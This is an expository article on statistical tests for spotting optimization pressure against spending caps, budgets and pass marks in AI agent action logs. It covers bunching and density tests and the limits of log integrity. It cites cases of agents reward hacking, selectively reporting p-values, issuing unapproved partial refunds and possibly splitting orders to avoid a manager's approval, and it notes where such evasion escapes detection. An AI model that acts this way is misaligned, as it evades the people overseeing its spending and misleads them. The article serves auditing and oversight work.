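# Statistical fingerprints of optimization pressure in AI agent action logs

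## Action logs, limits and the idea of a statistical fingerprint

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools such as a web browser or a payment service and using the results to choose its next step. The software around the model, known as the harness, usually records these steps in an action log, which lists the agent's tool calls in time order with their arguments, amounts, times and results.

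Many agents work under a numerical limit, such as a spending cap, a time budget or a pass mark. When people push hard against limits like these, the distribution of numbers in their records tends to change. Auditors see invoices just under an approval threshold, economists see reported incomes clustered at the edge of a tax bracket, and fraud investigators see invented figures that vary too little. A statistical fingerprint of optimization is a similar pattern in an agent's log, visible across many entries even when each one looks fine on its own. It does not prove wrongdoing, since an agent that does exactly what its operator wants can leave the same pattern.

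### A purchasing agent's log

In an invented example, a firm lets an agent buy office supplies. Orders of $500 or less go through automatically, and larger orders wait for a manager's approval. Here is one day's log.

| Time | Tool | Arguments | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:11 | search | "toner cartridge" | | 6 offers |
| 09:03:40 | order | 12 cartridges, vendor A | $493.20 | accepted |
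| 11:47:30 | order | 2 desk lamps, vendor B | $71.98 | accepted |
| 13:20:05 | order | 12 cartridges, vendor A | $493.20 | accepted |
| 14:15:52 | order | 1 office chair, vendor C | $538.00 | held for approval |
| 14:16:20 | order | 1 office chair (other model), vendor C | $489.00 | accepted |

The time is when the harness passed on the call. The tool column gives the function the model called, and the arguments are what the model submitted to it. The amount is the price of the order, and the result is whatever the tool returned. Real logs usually hold more. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists prompts, the model's responses and written reasoning, tool outputs, and metadata such as error codes and counts of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Written reasoning needs careful interpretation because it records only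 what the agent said, while a tool log can establish what the agent submitted and what came back (*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, 2026).

The gaps in the log matter more for what follows. The agent bought 24 cartridges for $986.40 in two orders. It may have split a single request made that morning, or two departments may have asked for twelve each, hours apart. The log does not contain the requests, so it is consistent with both explanations. It also omits the offers that the agent passed over at 14:16, a manager's remark in a chat that a cheaper chair would do, and anything the agent bought through a channel that the harness does not record.

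One extra field can settle such a question. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, built payment records to test fraud detectors, and only an identifier for each purchase intent separates a duplicate charge from a repeat purchase in those records. Some logs may hold too little information to test. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, note that a draft internet standard for agent identity sets seven minimum audit fields, which include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log with only those fields could lack the amount column.

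### Why people read logs

Agent benchmarks typically report only the final score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that this is not enough. A benchmark reduces a run of perhaps thousands of steps to pass or fail, and very different conduct can produce the same pass. An agent that fixes a software bug may have worked out the cause, or it may have copied the patch from the project's history. Copying the patch is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing the intended task.

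Part of their evidence is a study of τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents serve simulated airline customers. Using the logs of 13 models, they found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as ambiguous instructions and database errors. Without those tasks, the average score for solving a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the published scores had understated the agents' capability. The scores also obscured weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but simulated customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy.

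Kirgis and colleagues argue that logs are worth reading even when an agent succeeds, because a benchmark is meant to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and that depends on how it succeeded. They also argue that a better-built benchmark would not make this reading unnecessary, because no designer foresees every shortcut. Both points seem right. Cost is a harder objection to answer. Language models do much of the reading and make mistakes, and running long logs through them several times is expensive. Kirgis and colleagues think the information is still worth the expense.

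Statistical tests are attractive partly because they avoid that expense. They need only the numeric columns, and they can pick up a pattern that a reader of one run would miss. For example, sixty orders like the $489 chair in a month might be meaningful even though a single one is not. Dubois and colleagues suggest summary statistics as a basic first step. They also suggest looking closely at runs that barely passed or failed and at runs that nearly reached their message limits, though they note that faulty tools or poor task design could explain the latter.

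### Pressure, reference distributions and error rates

A limit is any numerical constraint or target that the agent faces, here the $500 threshold. Optimization pressure is how strongly something selects the agent's actions for a high score. The selection may come from training, from an instruction to get orders through quickly, or from an operator who runs the agent ten times and keeps the best result. The measure of this pressure is a distance between the distribution of actions logged under selection and the distribution of actions the same agent would have taken without it. An agent that buys whatever the requester names, at list price, is under hardly any pressure. If its score depends on same-day completion, avoiding the manager's queue raises the score, and the purchase amounts will probably shift.

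Detecting a shift requires a reference distribution, which is the distribution the logged quantity would have without the suspected behavior. It can sometimes be derived from theory. Otherwise, a good way to estimate it is a comparison run, in which the same agent does similar tasks with the limit removed or moved. Suppose 20 of 1,000 orders fall between $480 and $500 without the limit, and 65 of 1,000 with it. A statistical test then estimates how often chance alone would produce an excess of at least 45 orders.

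Every test makes mistakes. Its false-positive rate is the share of innocent logs that it flags, and its power is the share of logs with the suspected behavior that it flags. A test that flags 5 of 100 logs from agents that never split an order, and 60 of 100 from agents that do, has a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 60%. Loosening the threshold raises both. Srivastava and Paul fitted one set of fraud detectors to different allowances for flagging clean sessions, and the detectors caught 26% of attacks at an allowance of 1%, 44% at 5% and at 10%, and 69% at 20%. A power figure quoted without its false-positive rate is therefore close to meaningless. (Even the pair does not give the chance that a flagged log is guilty, which depends also on how common the behavior is.)

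Investigators look for three broad kinds of marks. The first is bunching, an excess of values just on the favorable side of a limit, such as many orders between $480 and $500. The second is numbers that are too regular, either because they vary less than the reference distribution predicts (under-dispersion) or because their digits occur in improbable proportions. The third is an unusual sequence or rhythm of actions, such as a cheaper order repeatedly following a held one within half a minute.

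No published study appears to run a digit test or a variance test on agent logs labelled for whether the agent was pushing against a limit. *Benford's Curse* (2025) covers digits in language models' answers, not in records of what agents did.

The closest match to the purchasing example is a class of sessions in Srivastava and Paul's benchmark in which an agent structures its payments so that each one is within policy and only the pattern reveals the evasion. The detectors flagged 53% of these sessions and 6.5% of clean ones. That difference is real, but it rests on 30 synthetic sessions, with a margin of about 19 percentage points either way, and the same people wrote both the attacks and the detectors. The detectors were also a mixed set of payment checks, not a bunching test.

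Data analysis provides better evidence that pressure against a limit shows up in an agent's numbers. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data from a job-support program that had no effect on any outcome and asked them for a compelling finding. The limit is a p-value of 0.05, the customary threshold for statistical significance. Theory supplies the reference distribution, in which an analysis fixed in advance gives a p-value at or below 0.05 for about 5% of such datasets. The agents reported a p-value in that range in 97 of 99 cases. This is selective reporting, which means trying several options and reporting one chosen for its result.

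### Three claims a test might support

Suppose a test flags the purchasing agent's log. The firm might conclude that the agent is optimizing, that it is optimizing against the $500 limit in particular, or that it is doing something the firm forbids. People easily move from one conclusion to the next, though each requires quite different evidence.

The easiest claim to support is that the agent is optimizing at all. This only requires that the amounts in its log differ from the reference distribution in a direction that raises its score. An agent told to find bargains should show this difference.

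To attribute the pattern to the limit, one has to show that the pattern changes when the limit does. If the firm raises the threshold to $700, the cluster of orders should move to just under $700. Agents' spending can change with a limit. On 72 tasks in *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), a test of spending decisions, all three models spent more as their budget grew, even though cheap evidence was enough to solve the tasks.

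But a pattern can also follow a limit because the harness enforces it. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) had two open models repair faulty programs while the harness blocked any call likely to take a run past a token cap. In one condition the agent was not told about the cap, so it could not have been aiming for it. Average use still fell from 10,088 tokens a run to 630, and 253 of 544 runs ended at the cap. Announcing the cap made little difference to the share of runs solved, which was 57.9% with the announcement and 60.7% with a neutral sentence of the same length, a gap within the margin of error.

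The effect of enforcement on a log depends on which quantity is limited. Blocking single orders above $500 removes the large amounts and adds none just below the threshold, unless the agent retries with a cheaper order. A cap on a running total is more misleading, because the totals of runs that would have kept spending cluster below the cap even if the agent is not aiming for it.

Whether an agent did something forbidden often depends on facts that the amounts do not show. In the US Army's rules for government purchase cards, *14-5. Split Purchases* prohibits breaking up a known requirement to stay within a purchase limit, and it defines the requirement by what the cardholder knew at the time. A cardholder who orders $6,000 of goods on Monday and another $5,000 from the same vendor on Wednesday has done nothing wrong if the second request arrived only on Wednesday. If the cardholder knew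 of both on Monday and the total exceeded the limit, the same two orders would be a violation, and no calculation on the amounts can distinguish the two cases.

An action can be within a limit and still not be permitted. In an experiment from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a support agent with a $500 limit per refund received a request for $1,200, which it should have escalated. In nine of 60 trials, it instead issued a partial refund within the limit, although the customer had not agreed to accept one.

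Statistics can provide considerable support for the claim that an agent is optimizing. With a comparison run and some knowledge of how the harness enforces the limit, they can also support the claim that the agent is working against that limit. When the claim is wrongdoing, they mostly help an investigator choose which requests and approvals to review.

### The log as a faithful record

Every test of this kind assumes that the log records events as they happened and omits nothing relevant. In practice, that is a strong assumption. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness writes the record. They compared 365 unaltered records with a ledger they kept outside the harness and found that 33 would have misled a reader.

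Nearly all of those came from SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding tasks that accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Calls with a bad argument left similar gaps. With one model, 19 of 28 runs had gaps from one of these causes. The records looked complete, and nobody had tampered with them.

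Such gaps can bias a test in either direction. If the purchasing harness dropped held orders, the table would no longer show the $538 chair or any sign that the agent had switched to a $489 chair after a refusal. If the harness instead lost some small orders, the share of orders near $500 would rise even if the agent's behavior hadn't changed.

Even if an agent doesn't hide its own tracks, something else may tamper with its log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious add-ons can overwrite. Cryptographic seals offer only partial protection. In a hash chain, each entry carries a digest of the one before it, which can expose later edits but not entries that were false from the start or never written. When Dai and colleagues made a harness write false entries in 28 runs, its hash chain passed verification every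 time.

A separate record kept by a second writer works much better. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues' outside ledger detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The law does not yet require anything this specific. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic event logging, from December 2027 for the first group of uses, but as Zhao and colleagues observe, it does not specify which records would settle a given claim. For purchases, at least, a second record usually exists already in the vendors' invoices and the firm's bank statements, and an auditor should reconcile the log with those before testing any amounts.

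## Why optimizing under a limit changes the distribution of actions

Values crowd at a limit mainly because the best permitted choice often lies exactly on it. Suppose the purchasing agent picks the price x of an office chair, and its score f(x) is the chair's worth to the firm minus its price. We assume for now that $500 is a hard cap. The agent must maximize f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ c, where g(x) is the restricted quantity, here the price, and c is the limit, here $500.

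### The best choice on the boundary

Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published the standard conditions for a solution in 1951. They introduce a multiplier λ, which works like a charge on each unit of the limited quantity. If f and g are smooth and some mild regularity conditions hold, the best choice x satisfies four conditions:

- f′(x) = λg′(x): a little more x adds exactly as much to the score as the charge takes away.
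- g(x) ≤ c: the choice respects the limit.
- λ ≥ 0: the charge is never negative.
- λ(g(x) − c) = 0: either the charge is zero or the choice uses up the whole limit.

The fingerprint comes from the condition λ(g(x) − c) = 0. If λ is positive, g(x) must equal c, so the optimum lies exactly on the limit. The multiplier λ is also the rate at which the best attainable score rises as c increases, so a positive λ means the agent would gain from a slightly higher limit.

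Suppose a chair of price x is worth 50√x dollars, so f(x) = 50√x − x. Without a cap, the agent spends $625, where spending another dollar would add a dollar of worth. With a cap of $500, it spends $500 and λ is about 0.12, so raising the cap by a dollar would add about 12 cents to the score. With a cap of $700, it spends $625 again and λ is zero.

The orders in a log have different ideal prices, and the cap changes only those whose ideal prices exceed it. Suppose the ideal prices of 1,000 orders follow a normal distribution with a mean of $450 and a standard deviation of $60. About 202 of them exceed the $500 cap. A perfect optimizer places those orders at exactly $500 and the other 798 at their ideal prices, so the log matches the reference distribution below $500 and has a spike at $500. If the firm raises the cap to $550, the spike moves there but shrinks to about 48 orders, and at $700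 it disappears. A test of whether a cluster follows a limit should therefore move the limit only a modest distance.

The spike is less sharp in real purchases. Catalogues offer only certain prices, so the agent may have to settle for a chair at $489. The $500 limit in the purchasing example is also only a threshold for approval, so the agent can still order a more expensive chair if it waits. Under the formula above, a $625 chair scores only about $7 more than a $500 chair. The agent stays at $500 if waiting would lower its score by more than that, and otherwise it orders the more expensive chair.

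### Policies at the corners

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding the results of its actions. It adjusts the agent's policy, meaning the probability of each action in each situation, so it changes all the decisions in a run together. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the set of possible policies geometrically. Each policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, counted with less weight on later steps. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The points for all possible policies fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A weighted sum over such a solid always reaches its maximum at a corner, and sometimes also along an edge or face,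 so at least one of the best policies is deterministic.

This makes the actions in a log less varied. One way Karwowski and colleagues vary the pressure is to give each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's long-run value and a smaller α means more pressure. If one of two actions is worth one unit more, the agent takes it 73% of the time at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 0.2. At α = 0.2, the agent therefore answers the same request with the same order almost every time.

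The possible policies form a solid with deterministic policies at its corners. A limit on average cost cuts through this solid, and each corner of the cut lies on an edge of the original solid, so it is a mixture of two deterministic policies. If the limit binds, some best policy is at one of these corners, where the average cost equals the limit. Suppose one of the two deterministic policies costs $10 a run, the other costs $40, and the limit is an average of $25. The agent can meet the limit by tossing a coin before each run to choose between them, and no single run will cost close to $25. A limit on an average may therefore be visible only in averages, and a search for clustered values in individual log entries could find nothing.

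OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of tasks for studying training under such limits. Simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, and the suite records how many of the 1,000 steps in each episode are unsafe. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode on average. Two of their algorithms used a multiplier that rises while the number of unsafe steps is above the limit and falls while it is below. Averaged over 18 tasks, these algorithms removed about 97% and 98% of an unconstrained algorithm's unsafe steps above the limit, and they earned 24% and 33% of its reward.

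That measure counts only cost above the limit, so it can't show how closely the robots approached the limit from below. Ray and colleagues do report that constrained training kept cost at the desired levels, and the multiplier explains why. When a robot stays well under the limit, the penalty on unsafe steps falls, and training then favors more risk for more reward. Another algorithm, which recalculated its penalty from scratch at every update, still left 59% of the excess cost because of approximation errors.

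Language models now go through similar training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, trained small reasoning models on mathematics problems under a budget for the average number of tokens in an answer. Their multiplier rises when the average length in a batch exceeds the budget and falls otherwise, reaching zero if the model stays within the budget. Ordinary training then resumes, much as the Kuhn-Tucker conditions require. With budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the average length fell below the budget during training and then stayed near it.

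On test problems, average token use did not match the training budget. The model trained with a budget of 2,000 tokens used 1,556 on average on the MATH problem set and 3,976 on the harder AIME 2024 competition. The budget clearly had an effect, since halving it to 1,000 cut the average over four test sets from 2,462 tokens to 1,643. But an auditor would have been wrong to expect the test averages to equal the budget. An optimizer learns to meet a limit on the tasks it trains on, and a different mix of tasks can move the average above or below that limit.

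The form of the penalty also affects the distribution. Liu and colleagues penalized only tokens above the budget. When they tried a penalty that also rewarded brevity below the budget, answers became extremely short early in training. A penalty like that pushes values away from the limit and may leave no cluster near it.

### How far inside the limit an agent aims

Agents rarely control the final number exactly. Shipping costs or exchange rates can change an order's total after the agent has committed to it. Suppose the final amount is the agent's target plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the agent tolerates a breach in 1% of orders. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the agent should aim at c − 2.33σ, where c is the limit. With c = $500 and σ = $4, it aims at about $490.70. An agent with σ = $1 can aim at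 $497.67, and one with σ = $20 must aim at about $453.50. The distance between the peak and the limit thus reflects how precisely the agent can control the total.

It also reflects the agent's tolerance for breaches. With σ = $4 and a tolerance of 10%, the aim rises to about $494.90. An analyst can separate the two influences because the width of the peak gives an estimate of σ. If the peak has a standard deviation of $4 and lies $9.30 below the limit, the margin is 2.33 standard deviations, which implies about one breach in 100 orders. (This assumes that the noise is roughly normal and that the log includes the breaches.)

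The tolerance need not be an explicit setting. Suppose each extra dollar spent near the limit adds b to the score and a breach subtracts L. Raising the aim by a dollar then adds about Lφ(z)/σ to the expected penalty, where φ is the standard normal density and z is the margin in standard deviations. The best aim is where this equals the gain b, so φ(z) = bσ/L. With b = 1, σ = $4 and L = $150, z is about 2.33 and the aim is again about $490.70. Doubling the penalty roughly halves the rate of breaches but lowers the aim by only about a dollar, to $489.60. Doubling σ lowers the aim to about $484. The position of a peak is therefore better evidence of precision than of the size of the penalty.

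Recent agent training includes both kinds of caution. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to complete tasks within a stated budget of steps, tokens or API calls (requests to other software). The agents saw their remaining budget at every turn. Two of the training methods aim to cap the probability of overspending at each budget, and this cap is the tolerance in the formula.

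Two other methods differ only in how they penalize going over budget. One scores any run over budget as 0, the same as a failure within budget, and the other scores it as −1. The harsher penalty generally kept more runs within budget, but its rate of success within budget was on average 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for the milder penalty. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsher penalty made agents more hesitant near the limit. That matches the direction the margin formula predicts, though success and compliance rates do not test its numerical predictions.

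The same experiments show that a limit on one logged quantity can also change another. With a budget of ten steps, agents from three of the budget-based methods made around 1.9 API calls per step, and with 32 steps they made about 1.5 or 1.6. An agent trained only on task success made around one call per step at every budget. Someone who looked only at the number of steps would miss this adjustment. In the purchasing example, the equivalent might be more orders per request as the threshold for each order falls.

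### Keeping the best of several attempts

Selection changes a distribution even without a limit. Suppose an agent draws n values independently from the reference distribution and keeps the largest. For 16 draws from a standard normal distribution, the mean of the kept value rises from 0 to about 1.77, and its standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.54. The spread narrows because the agent keeps a low value only if the other fifteen are even lower. If offers for a chair are normally distributed with a mean of $540 and a standard deviation of $20, the cheapest of 16 will average about $505, with a standard deviation of about $11.

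When options closer to a limit score higher, an agent that picks the best option will tend to act near the limit. Suppose an agent buying a chair with a $500 limit finds 16 suitable offers, at prices spread evenly at random between $400 and $500, and picks the most expensive because more expensive chairs score higher. The chosen price averages $494.12, against $450 for an offer picked at random. With n offers, the chosen price is on average $100/(n + 1) below the limit, so a longer search brings orders closer to it.

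The usual measure of how far selection moves a distribution is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each kept outcome, take the natural logarithm of its probability under selection divided by its probability under the reference distribution, and then average over the kept outcomes. The unit is the nat. The formula for the best of n follows in a few steps:

- Replace each outcome by its percentile u in the reference distribution, so that ordinary draws spread evenly between 0 and 1.
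- All n draws fall at or below u with probability uⁿ, so the largest has density nuⁿ⁻¹, while the reference density is 1.
- The divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹), which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u.
- For the largest draw, ln u averages −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this gives about 1.84 nats. The table shows how the effects grow when the reference distribution is standard normal.

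| Draws (n) | Mean of the kept value | Standard deviation | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.54 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 3.62 |

The first few draws change the values most. Going from 16 draws to 100 takes about six times as much searching but moves the mean less than going from one draw to four. The divergence keeps growing with more draws, which matters for detection because the divergence is the average evidence per entry that the best possible test could extract.

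The formula is exact when the score varies continuously, so ties never occur. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound for text, which comes in discrete outcomes. Many papers on language models had treated it as exact. In their example, a model produces a good or a bad output with equal probability. However many outputs one draws, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, because selection can at most turn a 50% chance of a good output into a near certainty. The divergence measured from a log that records only pass or fail has a similar limit.

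Beirami and colleagues also show that if no outcome has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16, this guarantees an error below 0.01 nats only if no outcome is more likely than about one in 48,000. Long texts may well meet that condition, but catalogue purchases usually won't, because the same 12 cartridges at $493.20 come up repeatedly. For such purchases, the formula may overstate the pressure considerably.

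Optimization pressure doesn't always reduce variation. Language models are often trained to maximize expected reward minus β times the divergence from the original model. The solution, which Beirami and colleagues also give, multiplies each outcome's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results. If the reward is simply the logged value and the original distribution is standard normal, this shifts the bell curve without narrowing it. At a divergence of 1.84 nats, the mean rises to 1.92, slightly higher than for the best of 16 samples, but the standard deviation stays at 1, so a test for under-dispersion would find nothing. If the reward instead peaks at a target t, for example r = −(x − t)², the same training with β = 1 cuts the standard deviation to 0.58. Selection toward a target narrows a distribution more dependably than selection for ever larger values.

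### Limits that leave no mark

A limit that doesn't bind doesn't change the optimum. The agent that wants a $625 chair behaves the same with a $700 cap as with no cap. Lamb and colleagues found that the success rates of their stronger methods often converged at larger budgets, which they take as a sign that the budget no longer constrained those agents much.

Some agents ignore a limit that should constrain them. The agent trained only on task success received the same budget messages as the others, but it used about the same amount whatever its budget was. Before any of this training, the larger of the two models stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. Even when agents were trained with penalties for exceeding an API-call budget, the number of calls they made depended mainly on task difficulty and comparatively little on the size of the budget.

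A weak penalty has the same result in theory. The normal density φ(z) never exceeds about 0.4, so the balance φ(z) = bσ/L has no solution when L is less than about 2.5bσ. With b = 1 and σ = $4, if a breach costs less than $10, the agent has no reason to stop near the limit and will raise its aim past it.

Noise can hide a limit even when the agent respects it. With σ = $50 and a 1% tolerance, the agent aims at about $384, and its orders spread over a couple of hundred dollars. That spread is nearly as wide as the ordinary variation between orders in the earlier example, which had a standard deviation of $60. Without a comparison run, the log would look like that of a firm that buys cheaper furniture.

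A hard cutoff can cause the opposite error, as with the token cap in the study by Nabi and colleagues. In experiments by Lamb and colleagues, one method stopped every training run before it could exceed the budget. They point out that staying within the budget during that training is no evidence that the agent had learned to stop by itself.

### Permitted savings and abuse

The score f, the limited quantity g and the limit c determine where the values gather, whether or not the firm permits the agent's method. An agent that chooses a $493 chair because the firm prefers orders under $500 leaves the same pattern in the log as one that splits orders to avoid the manager.

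Operators sometimes train agents to produce this pattern. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose training holds its average compensation cost to a preset budget. The penalty depends on both current and accumulated overspending. If the budget binds, average payouts should settle near it, as the operator intends. An agent that handed out needless vouchers to raise its satisfaction ratings would face the same budget and could have the same average payout.

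Reaching a boundary does not show that the agent's score has diverged from its real goal. Karwowski and colleagues optimized imperfect measures of a true reward in many small simulated environments. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. In the rest, full pressure produced at least as much true reward as lighter pressure. They drew the rewards at random, so these proportions are a poor guide to how often a purchasing agent would harm its firm.

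## Bunching just inside a limit

Economists developed most of the tests for bunching while estimating the effects of things like scholarships and benefits. They often do this by comparing people who barely qualified with people who barely missed out, a method called regression discontinuity design. The comparison isn't valid if people can choose their side of the cutoff, so economists check whether suspiciously many values lie on the favorable side. The same check works on a column of purchase amounts.

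### Counting on both sides

The simplest check is to count the actions on each side of the limit within a narrow window. Suppose the purchasing agent placed 100 orders between $480 and $520, of which 62 came to $500 or less and 38 came to more. If each order were equally likely to land on either side, the number at or below the limit would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The probability of a count of 62 or more would be about 1%. Doubling that to include equally lopsided counts in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02, so a test at the 5% level would flag the log.

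*A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019) applies this test to the 1994 mayoral elections in Turkey. The largest Islamic party won or lost by two percentage points or less in 100 municipalities, and it won 53 of them. The p-value is 0.62, so the result is consistent with 100 tosses of a fair coin.

The calculation is exact even for a short log, but it assumes that the orders are independent and that each is equally likely to fall on either side of the limit. Repeat purchases easily violate the first assumption. If 15 of the 62 orders are for the same item, 12 cartridges at $493.20, counting them as one order leaves 48 against 38, and the p-value rises to about 0.33.

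The second assumption fails when the reference distribution slopes. In the earlier example, innocent order prices had a mean of $450 and a standard deviation of $60. Orders therefore become rarer as the price rises from $480 to $520, and about 57% of the orders in that window fall below $500 even in innocent logs. With 100 orders in the window, the test would flag about 23% of innocent logs instead of 5%. With 1,000 orders, it would flag about 99%, so collecting more data makes this error worse.

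A narrower window helps because, within $5 of the limit, only 52% of orders would fall below it without bunching. But it holds a quarter as many orders. If the agent's behavior raised the true share below the limit to 62%, the test would flag about three in five logs with 100 orders in the window, but only one in five with 25. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik say there is often no clear guideline for choosing the window and suggest repeating the test in several nested ones. That is sensible as long as the auditor reports all the results.

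*Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics* (Bugni and Canay, 2018) describes a test that takes a fixed number of values closest to the limit, instead of all values within a fixed window, and counts how many lie on each side. Because a steep slope looks much like a jump, the paper's rule of thumb uses fewer values where the distribution is steep. For 1,000 orders with the prices above, the rule starts from about 17 orders, all within roughly $2 of the limit. The result is significant at the 5% level if at least 13 of the 17 lie on the same side.

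Detecting a small effect therefore takes a long log. Suppose the slope is negligible and the agent moves one in five of the orders just above $500 to just below it. An auditor who wants 80% power at the 5% significance level needs about 190 orders in the window. If the agent moves only one in ten, the auditor needs about 780. In the earlier example, a window from $480 to $520 holds about 19% of the orders, so the full logs would have to contain roughly 1,000 and 4,200 orders.

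### Looking for a jump in the density

The count ignores the slope. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, estimates it and then asks whether the density, meaning the concentration of values per dollar, jumps at the limit. The test has four steps:

- Sort the values into narrow bins, with a bin edge exactly at the limit so that no bin mixes the two sides.
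- On each side, fit a straight line to the heights of the bins. The nearest bins get the most weight, and bins farther away than a chosen distance h, the bandwidth, get none.
- Extend both lines to the limit. They give f₋, the density just below it, and f₊, the density just above it.
- Compute θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋ and divide it by its standard error, √[(24/5)(1/f₊ + 1/f₋)/(nh)], where n is the number of values.

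Suppose a log of 1,000 orders gives 6.5 orders per dollar just below $500 and 4.0 just above, with a bandwidth of $40. Then θ is about −0.49 and its standard error is about 0.22, so the p-value is about 0.03.

McCrary simulated 1,000 datasets without manipulation for each of three designs to measure the test's false-positive rate. At the 5% level, the test flagged about 6% of datasets with 50,000 values from a normal distribution. With 1,000 values, the rate was between 4% and 7%, depending on the bins and bandwidth. The rate was 5% to 7% for a distribution with two humps and the limit near the trough between them, which is a hard case because the density there is strongly curved.

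These figures are reassuring, but they come from smooth distributions and automatic settings. The result depends heavily on the bandwidth and hardly at all on the bin width. A wide bandwidth fits a straight line to a curved density, which can create a false jump or hide a real one, while a narrow bandwidth leaves few values to fit. McCrary prefers to start from an automatic suggestion, choose the bandwidth by eye, and report any departure from the suggestion. For data on US House elections, the automatic rule suggested 0.13 and McCrary used 0.02.

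Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2019), in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, avoid bins. They start from the cumulative distribution, the share of values at or below each amount, which an auditor can compute without choosing any settings. They fit a smooth curve, normally a quadratic, to this distribution on each side of the limit. The slope of a cumulative distribution is the density, so comparing the slopes of the two curves at the limit compares the densities. The method still needs a bandwidth, but the software can choose one from the data and correct for the resulting bias. On the Turkish elections, this test gives a p-value of 0.16. It uses 1,266 municipalities, up to about 30 points from the limit, while the count used 100 municipalities.

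Passing such a test is weak evidence that no manipulation occurred. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, ran 45 manipulation tests on data from 36 publications. In more than 44% of them, the data could not rule out a 50% upward jump in density at the cutoff.

### Whole numbers

A density makes little sense for quantities that take only a few whole-number values, such as steps taken or tests passed. Frandsen (2017), in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*, notes that the usual tests can perform poorly on such data and proposes one that uses the frequency of the value at the limit. If frequencies change smoothly enough between neighboring values, the frequency at the limit has a known distribution given the frequencies of its neighbors.

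In the simplest case, the frequencies of three neighboring values lie on a straight line, so the middle value should hold a third of the total. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and a log contains 8 runs scoring 59, 31 scoring 60 and 21 scoring 61. The expected number at 60 is 20, and the probability of 31 or more is about 0.3%.

Real frequencies seldom lie exactly on a straight line, so the test has to allow for some curvature. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2022) point out in *Regression Discontinuity Designs* that the analyst must set this allowance by hand. A larger allowance makes false alarms rarer but hides modest bunching. The plain binomial count also works on whole numbers and needs no such allowance, but it still has the earlier problem with slopes.

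### Measuring the excess

The tests described so far check for a jump, while a bunching estimator is used to estimate how many values moved. The analyst leaves out a window around the limit, fits a smooth curve to the counts outside it, and uses the curve to predict the counts inside. Comparing the observed distribution with this prediction gives the fraction of people who manipulated their value, according to the online textbook chapter *Specification Checks*.

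For the 1,000 orders in the earlier example, a well-fitted curve would predict about 106 orders between $480 and $500 and about 136 between $500 and $540. If the log has 150 and 92, there are 44 more orders than predicted just below the limit and 44 fewer just above it. An agent that replaced 44 chairs priced slightly over $500 with cheaper ones would produce this pattern.

Splitting orders leaves a different pattern. If the agent had divided 22 orders of just under $1,000 into halves, there would again be 44 extra orders below $500, but the 22 missing orders would be near $1,000 instead of just above $500. An auditor who looked only at the excess could not tell the two apart, which matters because many purchasing rules forbid splitting orders but allow buying a cheaper item.

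The weak point of a bunching estimate is the assumed curve. Cattaneo and Titiunik note that bunching designs lack nonparametric identification, which means that the data do not determine the size of the excess without an assumption about the curve's shape. Two analysts who assume different curves can therefore get different estimates from the same log. This is often unavoidable when studying people, but with an agent, a comparison run can replace the assumed curve with an observed one.

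### Heaps

Many numbers cluster for reasons unrelated to any limit. People round their incomes, scales have limited precision, and a catalogue may price every mid-range chair at $499. An agent that picks chairs without regard to a $500 limit would then still place many orders just below it.

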